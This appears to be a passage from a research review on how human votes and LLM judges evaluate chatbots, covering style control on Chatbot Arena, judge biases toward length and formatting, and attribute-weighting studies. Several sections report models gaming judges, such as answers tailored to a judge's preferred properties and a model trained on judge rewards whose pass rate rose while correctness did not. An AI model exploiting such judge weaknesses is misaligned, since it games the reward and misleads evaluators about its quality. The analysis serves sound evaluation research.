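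The equivalent check for a judge benchmark is to measure how well a predictor does without reading the content. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) reports that a predictor using features such as punctuation, formatting and fragments of spelling reproduced 67.4% of the human votes on MT-Bench, where guessing gives 50%. The paper calls the gap between such a predictor and the human ceiling a benchmark's "validation power". If the raters' 81% agreement with each other is taken as a rough ceiling, about 14 points are left in which a judge could show that it understands the answers. A judge could therefore get most of the way to the ceiling on surface clues, although this does not prove that people voted on appearance, because a longer answer often does contain more.

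Chen and colleagues also turn construct validity into two requirements for the judge. Its verdict should stay the same after a content-preserving rewrite and change after a meaning-changing edit. Meeting one requirement does not guarantee meeting the other, since a judge that always returns the same verdict meets the first and fails the second. They tested seven judges on edits that made scientific claims go beyond the evidence. With decision thresholds set so that at least 90% of verdicts stayed the same after harmless rewrites, the judges reacted to only 32% of the meaning-changing edits on average. In practice, then, a judge can be stable and still miss most changes in meaning. The edits were subtle, such as deleting a hedge, and none of the judges was a frontier model, so the 32% figure does not estimate how well the best current judges would do.

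Asking for separate scores on accuracy and style may not restore discriminant validity either. A good overall impression can lift every score, which psychologists call the halo effect. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), twelve models graded essays on several criteria, and their scores showed a mean halo correlation of 0.26. People's separate scores need checking too, because one group of trained human raters showed about as much halo as the models, though another showed almost none.

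### Three faults that need different cures

Better data collection can help, but the right remedy depends on what is wrong with the labels.

Some labels record taste. A person who knows that both answers about Jupiter are correct and prefers the polished one to the plain one hasn't made a mistake, and a more careful rater might well vote the same way. Benchmark designers can address this by asking which answer is more accurate, or by analysing groups of raters separately instead of pooling their votes. Judges seem to differ in taste too. *JudgeProfile* (2026) found that they agreed on a core set of attributes, such as completeness and rigour, in 81% of cases and on overall preference in 77%, although the core set favoured attributes that each judge rated consistently.

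Pooling people's preferences can hide the needs of a minority. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot for college applicants that asks its users whether they want information about Pell Grants, US aid for low-income students. Most users come from richer families and vote for other content, so the chatbot learns to leave the grants out. This gives the majority a small benefit but deprives low-income students of information they badly need. They prove that standard preference learning ranks answers by how often they would beat the alternatives, regardless of how much each voter cares.

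Other labels are wrong because the rater missed an error. Someone who doesn't know how long a day on Jupiter lasts may choose a polished answer that wrongly gives sixteen hours. Catching such mistakes requires a reference answer, an expert or some other check of the facts. Extra votes help when the mistakes are random, but if most raters miss the same error, adding more raters only makes the wrong label look more certain.

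Another problem is that raters must pick a winner even when two answers don't really differ. In a small study in *Judging the Judges* (2026), people chose between markdown and plain prose in 30 pairs with equivalent content, and their agreement was 0.53, barely above chance. Four of the five LLM judges tested on the same pairs chose markdown almost every time. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) calls answers that people give without having a real opinion "non-attitudes", and argues that high agreement with them is meaningless. Letting raters declare a tie or abstain freely would solve this problem.

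Forced votes cannot show whether people disagree, waver or have no preference. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves this for anonymous votes between two options. The same even split between A and B can occur when half the people firmly prefer A and half firmly prefer B, when each person wavers and would vote differently on another day, or when nobody has a preference and everyone picks at random because the form requires an answer.

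Asking the same people twice reveals lasting differences in taste. In the firmly divided group, two people disagree half the time, but each person repeats their earlier vote. Offering a tie or an abstention reveals how many people have no preference. Saravanan and colleagues show that telling the three cases apart requires both measures. Neither measure would expose an error that every rater misses, because those votes would be unanimous and stable.

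These distinctions can change which judge comes out best. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) compared five models from 2024 or earlier as judges of toxic comments. The human raters had to choose one option even if they found several reasonable. Their votes therefore don't show what share of those who chose "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic", so Guerdan and colleagues had to assume it. When the assumed share was 20% or less, agreement with the majority selected the best judge. At 30%, it selected Claude Sonnet 3.5, which would have matched people's decisions to keep or remove a comment 55% of the time, while Mistral Small would have matched them 84% of the time.

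Guerdan and colleagues simulated selecting a judge by its agreement with human raters, and found that rater error often harmed the selection less than forced choices did. But they simulated errors only in the human raters. When a judge makes the same errors as people, those errors raise its agreement with them, as happens with the presentation-only judge on five of the ten conflict pairs.

### Is agreement a good enough proxy?

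The strongest objection to this argument is that the mathematics is right but matters little. Better content usually comes with better presentation, because a better-trained chatbot tends to know more and write better. In the invented benchmark with only four conflict pairs, even the presentation-only judge picks the better content in 90 of the 94 pairs where the content differs. A developer who wants to know which of two very unequal chatbots is better doesn't need to know why the judge chooses correctly.

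Mistakes on individual comparisons can also average out. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) compared five models' judgements with human votes on 4,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena. Agreement with individual votes was low (kappas between 0.05 and 0.30). But Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each favoured the same chatbot as the voters in 22 of the 23 pairings where the voters had a clear favourite.

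The other judges did less well. GPT-6 Luna reached a clear conclusion in only 14 of these pairings and matched the voters in seven. The correlation between each judge's ranking of nine chatbots and the voters' ranking ranged from 0.17 to 0.89 across the five judges. Haiku 4.5 also came closer to the voters than Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, two larger and newer models from the same company. If agreement were a good measure of content judgement, the smaller model would be better at it. Han and Kim conclude more cautiously that its preferences were closer to those of Arena voters, which doesn't make its verdicts more correct.

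The proxy gets weaker as the chatbots get closer in content quality. Suppose X and Y answer 100 questions. Their content is equally good on 90, X's is better on seven and Y's on three, but Y's presentation is more appealing in 54 of the 90 equal pairs. A judge that never misreads content and uses presentation only to break ties would give Y 57 wins and X 43. Users might be happy with that result, but a ranking by content alone would put X first.

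Experiments on older models fit this pattern. *From Calculation to Adjudication* (2024) gave judges mathematics problems with one correct and one incorrect answer, and found that their accuracy depended strongly on the difference in ability between the two models that had written the answers. The paper infers that judges favour the stronger model, perhaps because it writes more convincingly, which makes them less accurate when that model is wrong and more accurate when it is right. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) notes that adding search systems of very different quality to a comparison can raise the correlation between human and model rankings even if the judge can't tell the best systems apart. This matters to developers comparing two versions of the same model, which are usually close in quality.

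Training is a bigger problem for the proxy, because the link between content and presentation is a feature of the answers chatbots write now, and training can break it. If a developer rewards a model for high scores from a judge, the model can raise its score by improving the content of its answers or by only making them more appealing, and the second is often easier. Conflict pairs that were rare when someone tested the judge may then become common.

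Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained small models on school mathematics using their own verdicts as the reward. The judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94%, while the share of correct answers stayed at about 20%. Zhou had deliberately kept accuracy low by suppressing the models' reasoning, and the gap between pass rate and accuracy was much smaller when the models could reason and got most answers right. The wrong answers that the judge accepted became shorter on average, so decoration does not explain the new mistakes. These answers looked like sound arithmetic, and a judge can mistake that appearance for content unless it works out the answer independently.

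How far such a weakness spreads may depend on its kind. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) distinguishes tricks that work for one particular answer, which stay within the training set, from tricks tied to a form of answer, which carry over to new questions. In the second case, a judge that only slightly prefers a certain layout might lose very little agreement with human preferences on a benchmark and still train a model to use that layout everywhere.

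## Statistical studies of what predicts human votes

Presentation is easier to measure than content because a program can count words, headings and bullet points. Most analyses of human votes therefore estimate the effect of presentation, subtract it, and treat what remains as a better guide to a chatbot's quality.

### How votes become a ranking

Chatbot Arena can't rank chatbots by their share of wins, because some face stronger opponents than others. It uses a Bradley–Terry model, which is the logistic choice model described earlier with one strength β for each chatbot instead of a utility for each answer:

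P(left chatbot wins) = σ(β_left − β_right)

A fitting procedure finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) explains that a tie counts as half a win and half a loss. The site then converts the strengths to a scale like the one used for chess ratings, where a 100-point lead means winning 64% of the votes.

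A chatbot's strength in this model reflects anything that makes people vote for it, including the length of its answers.

### Style control

In 2024, the ranking had two puzzling features. GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, stood very high, and the Claude models stood lower than many users expected. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), by the research group that ran the site, introduced "style control", which adds four terms to the model:

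P(left chatbot wins) = σ(β_left − β_right + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

The z values describe how the two answers differ in length (counted in tokens) and in their numbers of lists, headers and bold phrases. The γ values are the weights of those differences, and the procedure estimates them from the votes together with the strengths. Each difference is relative to the total:

z = (left − right) / (left + right), rescaled to a standard deviation of 1

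Before rescaling, the length difference is 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40 tokens. Because every chatbot has its own β, the weight on length depends mainly on repeated comparisons of the same chatbots. If X beats Y more often on questions where X's answer is unusually long, the weight on length goes up.

Length had the largest weight, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold. Between two equally strong chatbots, an answer that is one standard deviation longer wins 56% of the time, an advantage of about 43 rating points. An answer with one standard deviation more lists, headers and bold combined gains about 13 points.

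When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the weight on lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111. Long answers tend to contain more lists, so the weight on lists then included part of the effect of length. The weight on length can include part of the effect of content in the same way, because the regression has no term for content.

These are some of the changes in rank after the adjustment. Chatbots with very close ratings can share a rank.

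| Chatbot | All questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 6 → 6 | 4 → 3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |

The new ranking matched what many users believed about Claude and GPT-4o-mini, but LMSYS didn't check it against objective labels. *VisionArena* (2024), which ranked models that can read images, used a similar comparison to conclude that the highest-rated open model, InternVL2, ranked where it did largely because of response style, not capability. That conclusion assumes the adjustment removes only the effect of style.

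### How the method has changed since 2024

Chen, Chiang and colleagues added emojis and tone to the regression in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (2025). They used a language model to rate each chatbot's tone from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Very negative answers beat negative ones 65% of the time, probably because some users ask a chatbot to insult them. In the regression, however, tone mattered little compared with length, with weights of 0.03 for a very positive tone, −0.04 for a negative one and 0.24 for length. Emojis had almost no effect.

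Style control became the leaderboard's default view in May 2025. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site, now called Arena, removed style control from its ranking of web-search chatbots in August 2025 because style affected votes differently there. In March 2026 the site began turning a tenth of its ordinary chats into comparisons between two chatbots. Users in these comparisons favoured the answer on the left and chatbots from the company whose model they had just been talking to. Since May 2026 the regression has included a term for each bias.

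Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RSI Arena*, re-estimated the style weights on recent chatbots. They had ten AI agents each train an assistant from the same NVIDIA base model, and asked visitors to compare these assistants with one another and with NVIDIA's own. The agents then retrained their assistants using the votes, and visitors voted in a second round. In the first round, the longer answer won 72% of decisive votes. It won 57% when the two answers were similar in length, and 81% when it was more than 6.7 times as long as the other.

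| Feature | LMSYS, 2024 | RSI Arena, first round | RSI Arena, second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.169 | 0.394 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.294 | 0.222 |
| Headers | 0.024 | −0.007 | 0.117 |
| Bold | 0.019 | 0.223 | −0.007 |

The two rounds had only 795 and 1,096 usable votes, so some of this variation is chance. But in both rounds, the weight on lists was higher than in 2024 by more than the margin of error. The weights evidently depend on who votes, what they ask and which chatbots answer, so they are not fixed features of human preference.

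In the second round, NVIDIA's assistant and the one trained by GPT-6 Astra had almost equal ratings after style control, at 1,054 and 1,061 points. But in 65 extra battles between the two, voters chose NVIDIA's assistant 39 times and the other 18 times. The adjusted rating estimates how people would vote if the answers had the same length and formatting, whereas the answers these voters compared were not matched in this way.

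### Adding content to the regression

In *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences* (2024), Li, Zhou and colleagues tried to measure content as well as style. They took about 5,200 single-question comparisons from Chatbot Arena in which the user had picked a winner, and described each answer by 29 properties.

| Group | Properties |
|---|---|
| Basic (21) | harmless, grammatical, well formatted, non-repetitive, funny, uses rhetorical devices, admits limits, clear, friendly, informal, rich in information, persuasive, polite, complex wording, step by step, novel, interactive, cites supporting material, authoritative, relevant, lengthy |
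| Dependent on the question (5) | clarifies the user's intent, shows empathy, satisfies constraints, supports the user's opinions, corrects the user's mistakes |
| Errors (3) | no severe errors, no moderate errors, no minor errors |

GPT-4-Turbo, then one of the most capable models, rated most properties from 0 to 3 and counted the errors. A program counted the words. Each property then became +1 if answer A had more of it, −1 if B did and 0 if they were equal. For length, the shorter answer had to have fewer than 70% of the longer one's words before the difference counted. These comparisons, φ₁ to φ₂₉, went into a logistic regression:

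P(A preferred) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₉φ₂₉)

The regression was Bayesian. It began with the assumption that every weight α was probably close to zero, and moved each one only as far as the votes justified. Li and colleagues fitted it separately for different kinds of request, such as coding or advice, and did the same for the choices of 32 language models. For each property, σ(α) is the chance that an answer wins if it is better on that property and equal on the rest, so 50% means no effect. These are the averages for errors:

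| The answer has fewer | Chosen by people | Chosen by GPT-4-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Severe errors | 62.9% | 76.2% |
| Moderate errors | 52.5% | 58.0% |
| Minor errors | 49.0% | 50.1% |

People also favoured answers that supported opinions they had expressed, and disliked answers in which a chatbot admitted its limits. In casual conversation, length was the property they favoured most. For coding requests, the three properties they favoured most were novelty, richness of information and length, while the absence of severe errors ranked first for GPT-4-Turbo. On exam questions, the absence of severe errors ranked first for people too.

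The gap between people and GPT-4-Turbo is probably smaller than the table suggests, because GPT-4-Turbo both listed the errors and voted. If it mistakenly saw an error in an answer, that could affect both its count and its vote, while a human voter might rightly disagree. Four of the paper's authors checked a sample and agreed with 85% of the errors it had listed. Human votes also come from many people with different tastes, which pulls all the human weights towards 50%. Still, the human weight of 52.5% for moderate errors suggests that voters often missed them or didn't mind them.

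### Writing for the judge

Li and colleagues then tested whether someone who knew a judge's preferences could change a chatbot's score. They instructed four chatbots to write answers with the three properties the judge most preferred for each kind of request, or with the three it least preferred. They also trained two small models, Alpaca-7B and Alpaca-13B, on about 4,000 pairs labelled according to the judge's estimated preferences, or with those labels reversed.

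These are some of the results. AlpacaEval 2.0 scores are win rates against GPT-4-Turbo's ordinary answers, and MT-Bench scores are for the first turn, out of 10.

| Chatbot | Benchmark | Judge | Unchanged | Liked properties | Disliked properties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo, instructed | AlpacaEval 2.0 | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 50.0% | 81.9% | 52.0% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, instructed | AlpacaEval 2.0 | GPT-4-Turbo | 50.0% | 50.8% | 22.1% |
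| GPT-4-Turbo, instructed | MT-Bench | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 8.49 | 8.86 | 8.23 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, instructed | MT-Bench | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 8.15 | 8.28 | 7.56 |
| Alpaca-7B, trained | MT-Bench | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 5.41 | 6.15 | 4.46 |
| Alpaca-7B, trained | MT-Bench | GPT-4-Turbo | 3.90 | 4.61 | 2.88 |

The shift of "up to 0.59" on MT-Bench in the paper's abstract is a drop from 8.15 to 7.56. The largest rise from instructions alone was 0.37. Training had a bigger effect, raising Alpaca-7B's score by as much as 0.74 and lowering it by as much as 1.02.

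A higher score here may partly reflect better content, because the properties that GPT-4-Turbo liked usually included freedom from severe errors, and an instruction to avoid errors may improve an answer. But a short instruction can hardly have added much to GPT-4-Turbo's knowledge, so the 32-point gain under GPT-3.5-Turbo probably came mostly from how it wrote and how much it included. The gains were smaller with human judges. When two of the paper's authors judged answers to 80 AlpacaEval questions, the liked properties raised a chatbot's win rate by at most 3.75 points, while the disliked ones lowered it by as much as 20.

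### Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena

When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, its launch text, which the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog, advertised an Arena score of 1417 for "an experimental chat version". That version ranked second, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro, but *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts* notes that it was optimised for conversation and was not the model Meta had released.

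The site, by then called LMArena, published more than 2,000 of the variant's comparisons. The Decoder (2025) reported in *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests but struggle with long context tasks* that the variant's answers were consistently longer and more formatted, with frequent emoticons. LMArena also ranked the released model. AiNews reported that it came below older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a user's post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* put it in 32nd place.

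LMArena said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and that Meta's reading of LMArena's policy was not what it expected from developers. Meta replied that it often experiments with different versions and that this one was optimised for chat. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the entry had "Experimental" in its name and that the rules didn't forbid customised models, but nothing told readers the result didn't apply to the freely available model. By April 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) required developers who publish a score before release to confirm in writing that the tested model is the one they will release.

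The fall from second place to 32nd doesn't measure the effect of style alone, because the two versions may have differed in other ways. Ranks can also exaggerate a difference when many chatbots have similar ratings. But the experimental version did drop when Chen, Chiang and colleagues adjusted for length, formatting, tone and emojis, so part of its lead came from features that a program can detect without checking any facts. Voters weren't making a mistake by rewarding these features, since the site asked them which answer they preferred.

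### What the adjustment misses and what it wrongly removes

A regression adjusts only for the features included in it. Arena corrected for the advantages of left-hand answers and familiar companies only after its staff noticed them. Its style control has no term for flattery or false confidence, although Li and colleagues found that voters favour answers that support their opinions. If a confident wrong answer and a cautious right one have the same length and layout, every style difference z is zero and the vote counts in full, whichever answer the voter chose.

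The adjustment can also remove real quality. Suppose voters care only about content, and chatbot X's answers are on average one standard deviation longer than Y's because X explains more. Each standard deviation of extra length comes with enough extra content to add 0.25 to X's lead. The regression will give length a weight of 0.25 and rate the two chatbots as equal, although X's answers are better by about 43 points. If the content were equally good and voters simply preferred longer answers, the pattern of votes and the regression result would be the same. LMSYS's weight of 0.249 is therefore compatible with either explanation, or with a mixture of the two.

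LMSYS acknowledged this problem and gave the example of a reasoning question, where explaining the steps can make an answer both longer and better. The estimated weight on length can instead be too low. If long answers often contain padding in place of substance, some voters will penalize them, which lowers the estimate and leaves part of the appeal of length in the ratings.

One of the assistants in RSI Arena shows how hard it is to separate style from content. The assistant trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash came last in the first round, with a median answer of 61 tokens. Style control, which treats length as a matter of presentation, raised its rating by 91 points. After retraining, its median answer had 508 tokens, and its style-controlled gap to NVIDIA's assistant shrank from 207 points to 35. If only the length had changed and the adjustment had fully corrected for it, the gap would have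 stayed the same. Either the longer answers also had better content, or the adjustment had been too weak for such extreme differences in length.

In RSI Arena, style control did not make human ratings match objective tests more closely, although one might expect it to if it left a purer measure of content. Across the ten assistants, the correlation between human ratings and progress on 12 capability benchmarks was 0.73 without style control and 0.72 with it. The assistant with the best score on AIME 2026, a mathematics competition, came eighth in the adjusted human ranking. Ten assistants are too few to rule out a modest improvement, and mathematics contests test only a small part of what people ask chatbots. Style control reduced the correlation between an assistant's median answer length and its rating only from 0.78 to 0.72.

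Even after a perfect adjustment for presentation, a vote would still record only a preference, which doesn't show that the voter checked the answer. According to *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024), Chatbot Arena's filters served more to catch bots than to separate careful votes from careless ones. Huang, Wang and colleagues were stricter, counting a vote only if the voter had had time to read both answers. They also sometimes inserted an off-topic answer as a test, which voters passed 100 times out of 102. Those voters were clearly reading, but an off-topic answer is much easier to notice than a wrong date.

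Style control corrects chatbots' ratings but does not change the individual votes, which judge benchmarks use as preference labels. Suppose an answer that is one standard deviation longer beats one from an equally strong chatbot. Its estimated chance of winning under the style-control model is 56% instead of 50%, but this does not show whether length decided that particular vote. A judge that picks the longer answer for its length still gets credit for agreeing with the label.

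## Statistical studies of what drives judges' verdicts

Researchers fit similar regressions to the verdicts of LLM judges. An LLM judge is easier to study than a voter because it can compare the same two answers hundreds of times, each time on a different quality. A regression can then estimate how these judgements relate to the judge's overall verdict.

### Perception and weighting

In September 2026, researchers at Meta and three universities published *JudgeProfile*, which divides a verdict into two stages. The judge first compares the answers on separate attributes, such as clarity or factual accuracy (perception), then weighs the differences and picks a winner (prioritisation). Two judges may therefore disagree because they rate the answers differently on an attribute or because they give the attributes different weights.

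The team collected 50,013 pairs of answers from 17 public datasets, among them MT-Bench, Arena votes and several benchmarks with objective labels. The 21 judges ranged from 0.8 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters. They included Kimi-K3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and several sizes of Qwen3.5, but no model from OpenAI or Anthropic. Each judge gave an overall verdict on every pair and also compared the answers on 87 attributes, with a separate call for each attribute and each order of the answers:

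50,013 pairs × 21 judges × 87 attributes × 2 orders ≈ 182.7 million calls

These calls asked which answer had more of the attribute, which could be something bad, such as harmfulness. Each result became a number d: +1 if the judge chose answer A in both orders, −1 if it chose B in both, and 0 otherwise. The team then fitted a logistic model to each judge's own verdicts:

P(judge chooses A) = σ(b + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w₈₇d₈₇)

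The weights w describe how strongly each attribute is associated with winning, and b is a general leaning towards A. Li, Zhou and colleagues used nearly the same model for human votes, but GPT-4-Turbo supplied most of their descriptions of the answers, whereas here every judge described the answers itself. The fitted models correctly predicted about 82% of held-out verdicts.

### What judges agree about

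*JudgeProfile* reports that pairs of judges agreed on 91.9% of attribute comparisons when they chose the same winner, and still agreed on 85.9% when they chose different winners. It calls this "hidden consensus". These main figures cover 19 judges and leave out the two smallest, which chose whichever answer came second about 80% of the time.

In one pair, a user asks for the best home workout routine. Answer A explains that the best routine depends on the person and recommends seeing a doctor and a trainer, while answer B lists six exercises and some ideas for cardio. Of the 19 judges, 8 preferred A and 11 preferred B. All 19 found B more specific, and all 18 that answered consistently about insight found A more insightful.

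The consensus is much weaker on correctness. These figures cover all 21 judges. The last column gives the share of different-winner cases in which both judges gave a consistent answer about the attribute.

| Attribute | Agreement, same winner | Agreement, different winners | Cases covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 93.5% | 92.5% | 44.4% |
| Harmfulness | 92.2% | 91.5% | 5.0% |
| Hallucination rate | 88.8% | 89.2% | 13.6% |
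| Strategy quality | 91.0% | 68.4% | 21.6% |
| Final-answer correctness | 91.9% | 66.0% | 9.9% |
| Factual accuracy | 86.9% | 64.2% | 14.8% |

Of the 14 families into which the team sorted the attributes, correctness had the lowest agreement between judges that picked different winners, at 72.2%, where guessing would give 50%. The family that includes breadth and level of detail had 88.2%. So judges that disagree about the winner can usually agree on which answer is longer or more detailed, but less often on which one is right. Agreement also tended to be lower on the attributes that mattered most to verdicts, averaging 76.8% for the quarter of attributes with the largest weights and 87.1% for the quarter with the smallest.

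Agreement on correctness falls by 26 points when the winners differ, and there are two plausible reasons. Judges that disagree about which answer is correct will often choose different winners as a result. Alternatively, the features that draw a judge to an answer may also make that answer seem more correct. Asking about each attribute in a separate call stops the judge from seeing its earlier verdict, but the same features can still sway it both times.

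The attributes may also not measure exactly what their names suggest. Judges agreed 89.2% of the time on which answer hallucinated more, but only 64.2% of the time on which was more factually accurate, although the two questions should measure nearly the same thing. Perhaps some judges rate answers that make more claims as hallucinating more, whether or not the claims are false.

The 85.9% figure covers only the comparisons in which both judges' answers stayed the same when the order was reversed, about 22% of the possible ones. Without this check, the judges' first answers agree on attributes 76.5% of the time, practically the same as the 76.7% for overall verdicts. The judges gave overall verdicts in only one order, so these could not be checked this way. *JudgeProfile* acknowledges that the advantage of attributes depends on this filter.

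### Agreement about accuracy is not accuracy

Even perfect agreement on factual accuracy would not show that the judges were right. Suppose that in every pair one answer really is more accurate. When two judges disagree, exactly one of them is right, and when they agree, they are both right or both wrong. Their average accuracy must therefore lie between these limits:

(share of disagreement) / 2 ≤ average accuracy ≤ 1 − (share of disagreement) / 2

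If two judges agree on 64.2% of verdicts, their average accuracy could be anywhere from 17.9% to 82.1%. If they agree on 91.5%, it could be from about 4% to 96%. Low agreement means that mistakes were common, but high agreement is compatible with almost any accuracy.

Pairs of judges agreed on attributes almost as often when both went against a dataset's reference label (90.9% of attribute comparisons) as when both matched it (92.2%). The level of agreement would therefore hardly help anyone tell whether two judges had matched the label. Many of these labels record preferences, so going against one isn't always an error.

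In another pair, someone asks how to care for themselves after having a tooth removed. One answer recommends flossing and avoiding a dry mouth, and the other suggests asking a doctor. All 17 judges that gave a consistent answer found the flossing advice more specific. *JudgeProfile* notes that this is not evidence that the advice is correct.

Seven people in a study also found it more specific. They judged each of 23 pairs on overall quality and on two or three attributes. They agreed on 62.1% of overall preferences and 92.3% of attribute comparisons. For a question about which type of stand mixer to buy, all seven found one answer more concise and the other more vivid, but three preferred the first, three preferred the second, and one abstained.

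The results suggest that people and models can describe answers in the same way and still prefer different ones. The human majority and the model majority agreed on 54 of the 55 attribute comparisons, but they preferred the same answer in only 13 of the 22 pairs where most people favoured one. The study can't show how common this pattern is, because the team picked 21 of the 23 pairs on the basis that the models disagreed about them. The raters also gave their overall preference before comparing attributes, which may have influenced the comparisons.

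### Different judges, different weights

Harmfulness had the largest average weight and counted against an answer. Final-answer correctness had the second largest. Most benchmark designers would want judges to prioritize these two attributes. Formatting had about a tenth as much weight as correctness.

The judges differed widely from one another, which the averages do not show. When the team fitted every judge's verdicts to the same majority view of the attributes, Gemma-4-31B gave more weight to following instructions than to correctness, Gemma-3-27B gave more weight to empathy than to correctness, and Mistral-Small-24B gave its largest positive weight to formatting. Noise alone does not explain these differences. When the team split the data in half, each judge's two sets of weights were very similar (corrected reliability of at least 0.91), while the average correlation between the weights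 of different judges was only 0.61.

Different weights may explain why judges sometimes chose different winners with no visible disagreement on individual attributes. When two judges had both given consistent answers on at least 20 attributes and agreed on all of them, they still chose different winners in 14.5% of cases. This share fell to 7.5% when the minimum was 40 attributes, so some of the disagreement probably came from attributes that one of the judges had left unresolved. Chance may account for some of the rest, because each overall verdict came from a single call.

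Another test suggests that differences in perception matter too. *JudgeProfile* replaced parts of each judge's fitted model with parts from other judges and measured how accurately it still predicted the judge's verdicts. Replacing the weights lowered accuracy from 82.2% to 79.9%, and replacing the attribute judgements lowered it to 73.9%. The paper notes that the two replacements were not equally large, so the drops don't show how much each stage contributes to disagreement.

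### Raising the score without changing the judgements

The team then fitted new weights to each dataset's reference labels, using three quarters of the pairs and testing on the rest, but left the judges' attribute judgements unchanged. Average agreement with the labels rose from 66.48% to 71.97%, with gains for all 21 judges. The average gain was 3.99 points without RM-Bench, where the label could nearly be predicted from style. Agreement fell slightly on JudgeBench, whose labels record correctness.

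On the human votes from MT-Bench, average agreement rose from 62.1% to 78.5%. These are some of the results:

| Judge | Original verdicts | After refitting |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 73.6% | 78.3% |
| Kimi-K3 | 72.8% | 81.2% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 65.0% | 68.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 62.6% | 81.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 51.3% | 80.2% |

Qwen3.5-2B's original verdicts scored higher than those of Qwen3.5-397B, a model about 200 times its size, but after refitting, the larger model was 12 points ahead. Excluding the two smallest judges, scores ranged from 50.6% to 73.6% before refitting and from 76.0% to 81.4% after. Most of the original spread therefore did not come from differences in how well the judges' attribute judgements could predict the votes.

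Better priorities may not account for all of the improvement. Every test pair has a winner chosen by humans, so a judge that declares a tie apparently gets no credit, whereas the refitted model always picks a winner. This may explain why some large models scored so far below the 85.1% that Norman and colleagues found for Claude Sonnet 4.6 with ties left out. The refitted model also uses 174 calls per pair instead of one, which can average out some random errors. A fairer comparison would give the original judge the same number of calls.

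The right weights also depend on the dataset. When judges could tell which answer was more verbose, that answer was the labelled winner in 79% of comparisons in Nectar, whose labels come from AI models, but in only 27% in PPE Best-of-K, which includes comparisons based on correctness. Final-answer correctness predicted the winner better than chance in all 17 datasets.

On these pairs, a judge that simply preferred longer answers would score fairly well on Nectar and worse than chance on PPE Best-of-K, although its abilities would be the same on both. A preference score therefore measures both how well a judge reads the answers and how well its priorities match those behind the labels.

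Telling the judge which attributes to prioritize doesn't reliably set its weights either. The team listed each dataset's six most heavily weighted attributes in the prompt as criteria. This raised Qwen3.5-4B's agreement with the labels from 63.8% to 66.8%, but the weights implied by its verdicts moved further from the target.

### Overall scores and style scores in 2024

*Style Outweighs Substance*, an earlier study, reached a harsher conclusion about judges' priorities. It used Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark in which a judge compares a chatbot's answers to 500 difficult questions with those of an early version of GPT-4. The researchers changed the prompt so that the judge scored correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style before giving an overall verdict. The chatbots were mostly differently trained versions of Llama-3-8B, plus some GPT models and a very weak model from 2022.

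These are the average correlations between the chatbots' overall scores and their scores on each criterion, for four judges that included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet:

| Criterion | Correlation with overall score |
|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.963 |
| Correctness | 0.881 |
| Safety | 0.727 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 |

*Style Outweighs Substance* concludes from correlations that judges put style before factual accuracy and safety, but correlations don't show how much weight judges give each criterion. If the chatbots with the best style also gave the most correct answers, style would predict the overall score very well even if judges based that score only on correctness. The prompt also told judges that short answers typically score higher on correctness, which may have weakened the correlation between correctness and the overall score. *JudgeProfile* compared individual answers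 and controlled for the other attributes, which may be one reason it found large weights on correctness. It also used newer judges.

The judges scored correctness and style separately, but the two scores were closely related. Factor analysis is a way to find a few underlying quantities that could explain many scores. When it was applied to 12,000 judgements by GPT-4o, correctness, completeness and style all depended strongly on one common factor, with loadings of 0.81, 0.84 and 0.81 on a scale where 1 is a perfect relationship. Correctness also had a loading of 0.57 on another factor, while style had 0.33. GPT-4o evidently distinguished correctness from style to some extent, but a good impression usually raised both scores.

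The researchers also altered the answers of the top-scoring chatbot and had GPT-4o-mini judge them again. Changing one important fact in each answer lowered the chatbot's score by 13%. In one answer, advice to format data consistently became advice to format it inconsistently. Making the answers as short as possible lowered the score by 63%, and making them sarcastic lowered it by 96%. GPT-4o-mini tolerated a serious error surprisingly well, but the results don't measure how much weight it gives to facts relative to tone, because the changes differ in size. One false statement leaves most of a long answer intact, while the shortened answers lost helpful tips and the sarcastic ones were meant to annoy the reader.

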